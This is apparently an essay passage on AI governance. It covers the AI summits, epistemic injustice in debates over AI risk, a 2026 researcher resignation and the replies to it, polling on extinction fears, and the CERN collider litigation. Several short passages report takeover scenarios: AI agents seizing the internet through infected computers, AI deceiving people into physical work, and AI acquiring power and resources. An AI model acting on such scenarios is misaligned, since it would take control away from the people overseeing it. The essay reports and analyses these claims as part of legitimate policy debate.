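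India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. They include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, twelve African states, and 27 of the 29 Bletchley signatories. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". At Bletchley, governments had called it especially urgent to understand the "potential risks" of AI, while in New Delhi they wrote that understanding its "potential security aspects remains important". Most of the text concerns cheaper access, skills, scientific research and economic growth.

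Several poorer countries signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, while the leaders of ten rich countries avoided the details. The tone changed in Paris, with encouragement from both Macron and Vance, so the growing number of poorer countries at the summits doesn't fully explain the shift. India then "widened the lens" to development, in the words of The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

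Before a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups chose safety, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A government might rank capacity first because it wants to be able to judge the danger for itself, not because it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

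### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the standard account in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In her first kind, testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. She uses the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where white jurors in 1930s Alabama disbelieve Tom Robinson because he is Black. Her central case has three conditions:

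- The speaker receives less credibility than the evidence warrants.
- Prejudice causes the shortfall. Prejudice here is a judgement that resists contrary evidence because the hearer is in some way invested in it. An honest mistake about someone's reliability does not count.
- The prejudice is against the speaker's social identity, such as race, sex or class, so it follows the speaker from one part of life to another.

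Fricker also allows for a lesser version without the third condition. Suppose the referees of a scientific journal are prejudiced against a research method and mark down papers that use it. The researchers suffer a testimonial injustice, but Fricker calls it incidental because the prejudice does not affect the rest of their lives. People can also suffer testimonial injustice before they say anything, when nobody asks them because of prejudice.

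Hermeneutical injustice requires a gap in shared concepts that prevents people from understanding or explaining an important part of their experience. The gap must exist because people like them had too little part in forming those concepts. For example, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept making physical advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for what had happened and gave personal reasons, so officials refused her claim. Women who took up her case settled on the term "sexual harassment".

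Fricker set aside a third problem, the unfair distribution of education and information. It may be a serious injustice, but it need not involve disbelieving anyone out of prejudice.

### The complaint that a narrow group defines the danger

One of the best-known versions of this complaint comes from inside the field. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) criticises the ideas that shaped research on existential risk, meaning risks of extinction or a comparable loss. Cremer and Kemp worked at centres for such research in Oxford and Cambridge when they first posted the paper in 2021, and they call the study of global catastrophes vital. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists value the prospect of people becoming a different and better kind of being, total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, and strong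 longtermists think that effects on the distant future can matter more than effects on people alive now.

Under the approach's original definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of the field's funding.

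Cremer and Kemp argue that it is dangerous to give a small group special influence over everyone's future, and that a wider range of people should help decide which risks are worth taking. They do not claim that an unrepresentative view must be false. Their argument counts heavily against defending a training limit by appealing to trillions of future lives, but much less against A's argument, which depends on the safety of people now alive. But A's officials still have to decide how much people should give up for that safety, and a philanthropist in California may judge a delay in medical research differently from a patient who needs the medicine.

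Other critics study harm that AI has already done. Timnit Gebru, who calls talk of extinction a distraction, showed with Joy Buolamwini in 2018 that commercial systems for classifying faces by sex made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu reported racist and sexist labels in a large set of images for training AI, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then withdrew. The same year, Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued that people debating robot rights neglect those whom machines already harm.

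In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect the complaints each camp makes about the other, but warn that the two camps are partly a caricature. Critics of the extinction warnings say that those who issue them are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, who mistake their own priorities for impartial ones. The critics also accuse them of disregarding expertise on present harms, for example by treating bias as a political "pet issue". Some researchers say their employers punished them for raising such harms.

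### Testing the complaint about exclusion

Bletchley's guest list is weak evidence of prejudice because it doesn't show why people were left out. Choosing countries with advanced AI makes sense for a discussion of how to test models, but it is a poor way to learn how AI affects people. A nurse in Lagos who sees a diagnostic tool fail on her patients knows something that its developers may not. If the organisers assumed, out of prejudice, that people like her had nothing to teach them, she suffered the injustice Fricker describes, even though she never spoke. If they only wanted a meeting small enough to reach agreement, leaving her out may have been unwise, but it was not this kind of injustice.

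The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site. The panel also reported that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13 (The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*). These are serious inequalities, but they are part of the problem Fricker set aside. If a ministry has nobody who can test a model, other governments do not wrong it by doubting its opinion of the test results.

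They would wrong the ministry if, out of prejudice, they extended the same doubt to subjects it knows well. It may know exactly how its hospitals use a model, which languages the model handles badly and what happens when the electricity fails. When the United Nations introduced the panel's findings, it similarly noted that the evidence governments rely on may not reflect local realities.

The strongest evidence for hermeneutical injustice is the vocabulary. Bristow and colleagues point out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, a biased police system does not count as unsafe, even for the people it endangers. Calling such harms "near-term" suggests that people who worry about them are short-sighted. People in poorer countries had little part in choosing these words. But unlike Wood, people harmed by a biased system can usually explain what is wrong with it, because "bias" and "discrimination"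 are familiar terms. The philosopher Kristie Dotson's idea of contributory injustice fits their situation better. It applies when people have good concepts for their experience and more powerful hearers refuse to use them.

The complaint about exclusion seems sound in some individual cases and plausible when applied to the words officials use. But the guest lists and declarations do not provide the evidence of prejudice needed to support it as a general charge against the summits.

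### The complaint that people laugh at the warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter. Researchers who study AI's present harms replied that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention. According to Bristow and colleagues, people who warn of catastrophe complain that such opponents often insult them instead of arguing, calling the warnings fearmongering, pseudo-religion or "criti-hype" (criticism that repeats the industry's exaggerations). Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism. Some critics trace the extinction warnings to these movements, and the movements to eugenics. People who issue the warnings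 call this unfair, and some say that colleagues punish them socially or professionally for speaking in good faith.

The Paris summit gave people warning of AI catastrophe another grievance. Yoshua Bengio had published the first International AI Safety Report a week earlier, but according to CSIS he discussed the risks it covered mostly at side events. Safety was almost absent from the official documents. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

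But being outvoted or left off an agenda is different from going unheard. The first summit was mainly about the concerns of people who warn of AI catastrophe, and Bengio went on to co-chair the UN panel. Many of their critics also gave reasons, which a reply to the insults alone does not address. They objected that the warnings did not explain how AI would kill everyone, that the probabilities had no evidence behind them and that comparisons with nuclear weapons were misleading.

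Even when people laugh at the warnings without examining them, Fricker's third condition is hard to meet. Believing that AI may cause extinction is not a social identity like race or class, and it rarely affects how a bank or court treats someone. The researchers are more like the scientists whose method the referees dislike, so at most they suffer the incidental kind of testimonial injustice.

One of the criticisms of them does mention social identity. If a minister rejected a researcher's argument because he was a rich white man, that would be closer to Fricker's central case than calling him a science-fiction fan. The injustice would probably still be incidental, since that identity seldom reduces a person's credibility elsewhere. But the same facts can support a fair criticism of the group, because people with similar lives may overlook the same things. The sensible response is to consult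 others as well, without disbelieving the people already consulted.

### Money and credibility

Well-funded experts can suffer testimonial injustice. One of Fricker's examples is Marge Sherwood in the film of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, who lives comfortably in Italy and rightly suspects Ripley of murder. The victim's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Money did not protect her, because the wrong was his failure to take her word seriously. But money does make such a wrong easier to repair, since a researcher with a large grant can publish a reply or rent a hall beside the summit, which the nurse in Lagos probably can't do.

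Calling someone a salesman is different from calling them a crank. People who make AI may gain from warnings that make their products sound powerful, so a hearer has good reason to check what they say. But the suspicion becomes a prejudice if nothing can change it. For example, a minister might dismiss a company's warning as advertising, then dismiss it as advertising again when it comes from a university researcher with no financial stake in the company.

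### Being wronged does not make a person right

Both camps sometimes write as if unfair treatment supported their conclusions. But people are ridiculed for true claims as well as false ones, so ridicule does not help to tell them apart. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, Tom Robinson is telling the truth when prejudiced jurors disbelieve him, but a guilty man could have faced the same prejudice.

Correcting a prejudice can still change what a hearer should believe. Suppose B's ministers put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and ignore a group of researchers they consider cranks, who would be five times as likely to issue their warning if the danger were real as if it were not. Once the ministers listen properly, they should multiply the odds by five, raising their estimate to about 0.5 per cent. But if the researchers would have issued the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 0.1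 per cent. Neither result depends on how badly the ministers behaved.

Similarly, the nurse's testimony should change A's and B's estimates of how often medical AI fails. It bears on extinction only indirectly, through A's claim that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers intend. Failures in languages and hospitals that the developers never considered are evidence for that claim. A's scientists therefore have their own reason to collect the testimony that critics accuse them of ignoring.

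### A hearing

Both complaints are reasons to give the people making them a hearing. Fricker's remedy is for hearers to notice when prejudice may have lowered their opinion of a speaker and adjust for it. Ministers cannot do this reliably by introspection, but they can publish the strongest objections they received and answer them.

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries said that they wanted to identify thresholds at which an AI system's risks become severe. If they later decided that this was impossible or unwise, the researchers who had asked for thresholds should at least have received an explanation, but being heard did not entitle them to the thresholds themselves. The developing countries that asked for capacity in 2026 can likewise expect a reasoned answer, but not necessarily the money.

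### Seats

Exclusion is also a reason to give excluded people seats, which could make decisions more accurate because people from different places are less likely to make the same errors. In the earlier panel of 41, the three schools of thought gave a correct majority 65 per cent of the time. Adding four more schools of the same size, equally reliable and independent, would raise that to 71 per cent. If the new schools were right only half the time, it would fall from 65 to 59 per cent.

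Summit organisers should therefore choose participants for each question by what they know about it. A delegate with no technical advisers may be guessing about whether a model can design a pathogen, but may be the most reliable person present on what a poor country would lose under a training limit or which failures matter most in its clinics.

Giving governments seats at the summits doesn't settle who speaks for the people AI has already harmed. A government that buys a biased AI system for its police doesn't want to publicize the system's faults, so the people harmed by it would need some way to speak for themselves.

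### Capacity

The argument for capacity has the strongest support, and it does not require proof of prejudice. By Badano and Bonotti's standard, A's test results are accessible everywhere, because people in any country could have learned to check them. But that does not help a government that must decide next year whether to sign a treaty and has not trained the experts to check them. If A wants to bind B based on those results, it should help B check them, at least if B cannot afford to do so alone.

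B's scientists would need access to the models as well as training, because developers decide what government experts see. A could require its own companies to provide that access. Governments have already agreed to limited steps of this kind. In Seoul, ministers planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes, and the New Delhi endorsers recognised a voluntary library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI.

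B's ministers can support these measures even if they expect to find nothing, because a sceptic with good evaluators is harder to ignore. A takes a risk, since some of what it shares could help B's laboratories build stronger models. A could reduce that risk by letting B's experts run tests on A's premises.

### Why neither complaint supports a veto

A person whose word has been unfairly discounted deserves to have it given proper weight, but not more weight than everyone else's. If B stayed out of the summits because nobody invited it, an invitation and a fair hearing would meet the complaint. Likewise, the people who warn of extinction would not be entitled to impose a halt on the rest of the world even if every government in Paris had mocked them.

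B may still have a veto for another reason. Convergence theorists give one to anyone whom a rule would coerce without sufficient reason, and international law generally lets a state stay out of a treaty it does not want. These grounds would equally protect a rich, well-informed and widely respected government, so they do not depend on what B knows or how others have treated what it says. If A invites B, shares its evidence and answers its objections, B's ministers can still refuse the limit, but they can no longer cite their exclusion as the reason.

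## The warnings of September 2026: asking the public to trust insiders

A can give B its test results and help B's scientists check them. It cannot do this with all the evidence behind its fears, because some people who warn of catastrophe rely on what they have seen and heard inside AI companies. Outsiders cannot examine a company's unreleased models or read its internal messages, so they have to decide whether to take an employee's word. Many Americans faced that decision in September 2026, after a researcher resigned and told the public that his colleagues thought AI could kill everyone.

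### A resignation and an estimate

People in the industry had given such warnings before. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement did not include a probability or a description of how people would die. Staff of AI firms followed with a letter in July 2026.

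Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible to the press but express fear in private.

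Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what they believed. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That is at least as high as A's estimate and covers a shorter period. Hubinger also wrote that current models do not threaten extinction, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system.

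On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and both the United States and China to slow development, though he acknowledged that a slowdown in both countries would be hard to achieve. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly supported him, according to GZERO Media, but President Trump rejected the idea.

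### The replies

The Washington Post's editorial board accepted that the people raising the alarm work closely with AI, but denied that this gives them "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become". The board argued that they also cannot know how society will adapt, and that their warnings might lead Congress to overregulate. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes the editorial alongside other sceptics.

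The political scientist Ian Bremmer, writing for GZERO Media, objected that AI companies gain from the alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and talk of an all-powerful product excites investors. A slowdown would also suit companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres. Bremmer rejects the extinction claim, but he still expects AI to cause serious crises and wants an independent international body to govern it with binding rules, much as central banks guard against financial collapse.

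He also called the argument for extinction vague. When pressed for details, Coxon mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that Coxon later admitted on X that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on it.

The complaint is fair, but it does not refute the claim. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and Coxon could say the same about people facing a far more intelligent system. But the beginner can look up the grandmaster's past games, and there is no such record for a superintelligent system.

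Critics can also check detailed scenarios. Gulf News reports that researchers at RAND, an American think tank, concluded in 2025 that AI could not then cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if armed forces gave AI a part in the decision. A government that fears this scenario can propose a rule to prevent it, such as keeping AI out of launch decisions, and B might agree at once.

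### Testimony as a public reason

People rely on testimony for most of what they know about science, so a rule against using it in politics would exclude nearly all expert advice. Badano and Bonotti test a reason by whether an ordinary person could have learned to check it. This test works for climate science, whose data anyone can study, but not for an unreleased model. A lawyer could spend ten years learning how AI systems work and still be unable to examine a model that a company keeps secret.

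The Post's objection holds for the forecast of extinction, because nobody has observed a superintelligent system. It is much weaker against the insiders' reports about models and colleagues, on which the forecast is partly based. Hubinger knows how some of Anthropic's unreleased models behave, and independent evaluators could confirm his account if the company gave them access. Coxon knows what his colleagues told him, and some of them have confirmed it.

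The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a way for people to judge experts whose work they cannot follow. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can find out whether a speaker has the relevant expertise, is honest, and responds responsibly to evidence and criticism, and whether other experts agree. Her main example was global warming, where she thought these questions had clear answers.

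If Anderson is right, an expert's credibility can be accessible even when the expert's evidence is not. Similarly, jurors who did not see a crime can consider whether a witness had a clear view, has lied before or stands to gain from a conviction. Sceptics can ask similar questions about Coxon and Hubinger, and believers can ask them about the critics.

### Expertise

Anderson ranks speakers by how close their training and research are to the question, with laypeople at the bottom, scientists from other fields above them, and the recognised leaders of the field at the top. Hinton therefore ranks above Coxon, whom Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes as a junior researcher. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

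The ranking works only once people know which field the question belongs to. Hubinger is an expert on whether training gives a model the goals its developers intend, but whether a far more capable system would defeat humanity depends on other things as well. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a column in The Korea Times (2026), draws a comparison with the American project to build the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that the Los Alamos laboratory, where the famous physicists worked, took 4 per cent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80 per cent. On this view, an AI system might design a weapon brilliantly and still lack the factories to make it.

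A could reply that such a system might steal money, or deceive people into doing the physical work. Coxon expects future systems to acquire "real power and resources". But people who study fraud, supply chains or policing probably know more than he does about how easily a machine could do that. The linguist Emily Bender makes a related complaint in Prospect, that the news media treat people in the industry as the experts and the critics as sceptics, although the subject needs many kinds of expertise.

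Some critics pass the same test better than others. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Gulf News that the extinction arguments "don't really hold water" and called them science fiction. He probably knows more than Coxon about what hackers can do. The Post's editorial writers are no better placed than Coxon to foresee machines that do not exist. Their advice to be patient is good only if there is time to wait, and the claim that there is time is also a forecast.

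### Honesty and money

Anderson judges honesty by factors such as conflicts of interest and past deceptions. Coxon told the news site Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and that he left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He therefore had nothing to gain financially from raising the company's value. He also made statements that weakened his own case, including that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals and that today's models pose no risk of extinction.

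Giving up money is evidence that he is sincere, not that he is right. People have also made great sacrifices for false prophecies.

Hubinger still works for Anthropic, so some people will doubt that he believes his own estimate. According to Coxon, staff there expect someone to build superintelligence anyway and think that they would do it more responsibly. If so, Hubinger can consistently believe his estimate and keep his job. But any company could use the same reasoning to carry on, so an outsider can infer little from his choice to stay about how dangerous he thinks the work is.

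As Bremmer says, Amodei's company may profit from both hype and a slowdown. In *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a Hindustan Times columnist adds that Altman and Musk could agree to pace development without giving up much, because the leading companies were already holding back models for fear of lawsuits. The critics have interests too. Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, co-founded an AI company in 2025 that could lose money under heavier regulation. Guerrero-Saade sits on a risk council at OpenAI, one of the companies whose arguments he dismisses.

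How much weight a warning deserves depends partly on whether the speaker stands to gain from it. Suppose a listener starts with a 1 per cent estimate of the danger, and a company that wants publicity would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 1.5 per cent. If the company had nothing to gain, and would issue a false alarm only 10 per cent of the time, the same warning should raise the estimate to about 8 per cent. The profit motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but critics who move from "they profit from this" to "it isn't true" wrongly treat the warning as evidence that AI is safe.

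Coxon's remark about what people say in private raises a different problem. If senior researchers soften their public statements, listeners cannot take those statements at face value, especially the reassuring ones. But the claim is hearsay. Hubinger has confirmed it in his own case, and so has Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, who backed Coxon in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). The other researchers remain anonymous.

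### Responsiveness to evidence

In Anderson's account, responsible experts let others check their work and stop repeating a claim once someone has refuted it. Hubinger offered his figure as a personal opinion, which gives critics no reasoning to test. Coxon has been more specific about timing, telling the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Amodei warned in September that AI agents working together could, within months, have the means to seize control of the internet through a network of infected computers. Neither claim mentions extinction, but both concern the near future, which makes them more useful than a forecast for 2100. However, both men said "could", so almost any outcome would be consistent with their claims unless they state what would show that they were wrong.

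Some of their critics make claims that are no easier to test. Bremmer compares the alarm with past panics over printing, radio and television. He lists only panics that look foolish now, so his list cannot show how often warnings about technology turn out to be mistaken. A fair list would also include the warning about spray cans and the ozone layer, which proved correct. Guerrero-Saade says the arguments appeal to a "childish style of thinking", but that describes the people who believe them and would not help B's ministers decide whether to believe the arguments.

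The Korea Times column does better. It attributes AI's successes in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting to plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right answers, and it predicts slower progress on problems such as curing cancer. If AI soon advanced just as fast on problems where feedback is slow and messy, the columnist would have a reason to reconsider.

### Agreement among experts

Anderson's method gives a clear result on warming because climate scientists agree about it, but AI experts are so divided about extinction that a layperson has no common view to adopt. Coxon spoke of a consensus that the next year or two will be decisive, but he was describing his colleagues at Anthropic. Their views are not independent, because they chose to work at a company known for its concern with safety and they talk to one another every day.

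There is also little sign of a wider consensus among people in technology. In a YouGov survey in early 2026, 43 per cent of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, and 51 per cent were not. Among all Americans the figures were 41 and 45 per cent. This is a rough measure, since the industry includes people whose work is unrelated to AI, and the question did not single out AI.

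A single resignation is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Suppose the leading companies have 5,000 employees between them, and each employee has a one in 1,000 chance per year of quitting in public alarm if there is no real danger, and a one in 200 chance if there is. Even without any danger, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one employee will quit in a given year, so news of one resignation is almost no evidence of danger. The total would be informative, because about five resignations a year would be expected without danger and 25 with it.

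An independent body could anonymously survey the staff of every leading company, asking for their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, their reasons, and whether they had seen safeguards fail. The results would show whether the private fear Coxon describes is typical. B's ministers ought to welcome such a survey if they suspect he is exaggerating.

A survey would still measure only beliefs. The independent evaluators Amodei proposes could do more, because they could check insiders' reports about models. If they published their findings, they would replace some of the testimony with evidence that other scientists could assess. The public would no longer have to trust Hubinger about existing models, though the evaluators could not check forecasts about future machines.

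By Anderson's tests, the public has good reason to believe that some well-placed researchers are sincerely afraid, and to want someone to look into it, but not to adopt Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent.

### What Americans told pollsters

Before the resignation, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how concerned they were about "the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause the end of the human race". Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely. A few days after the resignation, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico, with results reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month.

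| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | Concern about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned, 38% not, 18% unsure |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13 to 15 September | The size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
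| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 25% not |

The figures of 45 and 73 per cent do not show that concern rose, because the questions differ too much. Saying that something "could potentially threaten" survival is a much milder claim than saying it "will cause" the end of the human race. Answers to two questions that pollsters repeated during 2026 changed only slightly. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI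 but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rapid rise in concern, based on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September.

Concern also doesn't show that people think extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 may be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible. Even answers about likelihood need careful interpretation. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44 per cent of Americans called AI an at least somewhat likely cause of human extinction, and 25 per cent said the same of an alien invasion. Jain found that only 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, although 27 per cent thought it likely to wipe out humanity. Perhaps those 27 per cent see nothing that politicians could do, or perhaps many of them do not quite believe it.

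Political loyalty may also be starting to shape people's answers. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had access to the same news, so the difference probably has something to do with whom they trust. In Politico's poll, however, 17 per cent of both left and right thought destruction almost certain.

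### What a majority may conclude

In Politico's poll, 63 per cent of Americans, summed across response categories, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warns against treating majority opinion as a good guide to the truth on this question. The jury theorem explains why, since it makes a large majority strong evidence only if its members judge independently. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If most people formed their opinion from the same few warnings, Politico's figure mostly measures how many people heard Coxon and believed him.

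The majority also can't justify a law to the minority by pointing to its own size. Sixty-three in a hundred is close to the share in the earlier example, where sixty people out of a hundred wrote their religious doctrine into law. The case of AI is better in one respect, because evidence can bear on it. But officials have to produce that evidence, because a sceptic can't assess the danger from hearing only that most people are worried.

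Majorities have a much better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that a new model carried a one in 1,000 chance of disaster and would bring better medicines. Whether to accept that trade-off is a question of value, and elections are a reasonable way to settle it. On a similar question in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely, and 23 per cent to stay ahead of other countries. An outvoted minority could accept the majority's choice as fair while still thinking the majority wrong about the danger.

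Even so, the polls do not support every rule A might want. Only 48 per cent of Politico's respondents favoured a pause in development, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But most also want the country to develop AI faster than China, and very few want to stop development altogether. The pollsters questioned only Americans, so their results give B's citizens no reason to accept an American rule.

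The result that should matter most to a sceptic is that 86 per cent of adults in the Quinnipiac poll supported a more modest measure, making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so at least 13 per cent of adults supported the standards without sharing that concern. They make up nearly half of everyone who did not express it. They may have been thinking of fraud, hacking or lost jobs, or of the leaders of AI companies, whom 74 per cent of respondents trusted little or not at all.

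## A particle collider and hormone-treated beef: how courts handled contested risk claims

A's ministers can point to frightened researchers and worried voters, and B's to experts and voters who are calm. If the two governments went to court, the judges would have to decide which side bears the burden of proof and therefore loses if the evidence is inconclusive. They would also have to decide how far to trust a government's own reading of the science. Tribunals faced both questions in two earlier disputes. In one, a woman wanted her government to restrain a particle collider that she feared would destroy the Earth. In the other, Europe had banned hormone-treated beef that the United States and Canada considered safe.

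### CERN's case for the collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel. The machine makes protons collide at almost the speed of light so that physicists can look for particles that theory predicts but nobody has seen. A single collision releases only about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other, but in a space far smaller than an atom. If space has extra dimensions too small to notice, as some theories propose, that concentration of energy could produce a microscopic black hole. Critics feared that such a black hole would settle inside the Earth and consume it, perhaps within five years.

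Before the collider started, CERN's management asked five physicists to review the danger. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied mainly on natural collisions between the Earth and cosmic rays, fast particles from space that sometimes carry far more energy than the collider can produce. Every second, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ rays of at least the collider's energy hit each square centimetre. Multiplying by the Earth's surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and its age of 4.5 billion years gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The collider's two main detectors would together record about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand such experiments. The equivalent for the visible universe is about 10³¹ experiments.

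The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because a particle that a cosmic ray creates keeps much of its speed and may fly straight through the Earth, while one created by two beams meeting head-on may be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even if it started fast, so if the collider could make such black holes, cosmic rays would already have left billions there. Neutral black holes might escape the Earth, but not a white dwarf or a neutron star, the extremely dense remains of dead stars. Cosmic rays have bombarded those stars too, and astronomers can still see them. The physicists also expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, though no experiment had directly confirmed this.

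Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked in its own theory division. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, points out that CERN had presented the panel behind its 2003 safety report as independent but never made that claim for the 2008 group. By then, new theoretical work had weakened part of the 2003 argument. People should be wary of a safety case whose reasons change while its conclusion stays the same, but here the new reasons were better because they depended less on untested theory and more on observations of stars, which anyone with a telescope can check.

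### A case that few courts could hear

Opponents of the collider sued in the United States and Europe. An American court dismissed one suit for lack of jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights refused after three days to order the project suspended, according to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, a blog post sympathetic to the critics. *The Black Hole Case* describes how obstacles like these kept courts from ruling on whether the collider was dangerous. CERN, which built the collider, is an international organisation with immunity from its member states' courts, so people who thought the machine would kill them had little chance of bringing CERN before a judge.

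A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider, therefore took action against Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states. She wanted the government to use its membership rights to limit the collider to energies that older machines had reached without harm, at least until experiments had refuted the warnings. The lower courts rejected her request for an urgent order. In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

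*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report, quotes the judges as finding the claimant "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". She lost for that reason, but the court's order is more favorable to people who warn of catastrophe than the headline suggests.

### What the size of the harm changes

The right to life in the German constitution obliges the state to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. The judges held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Science must "practically exclude" the possibility that a research project will cause a disaster on an apocalyptic scale. If experts are discussing a comprehensible way for such a disaster to happen, or cannot fully rule one out, the authorities must take suitable precautions and stop any part they themselves are taking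 in the dangerous activity.

Because the alleged harm was the destruction of the Earth, the complainant did not need to show that it was likely. But the judges held that she still had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause it.

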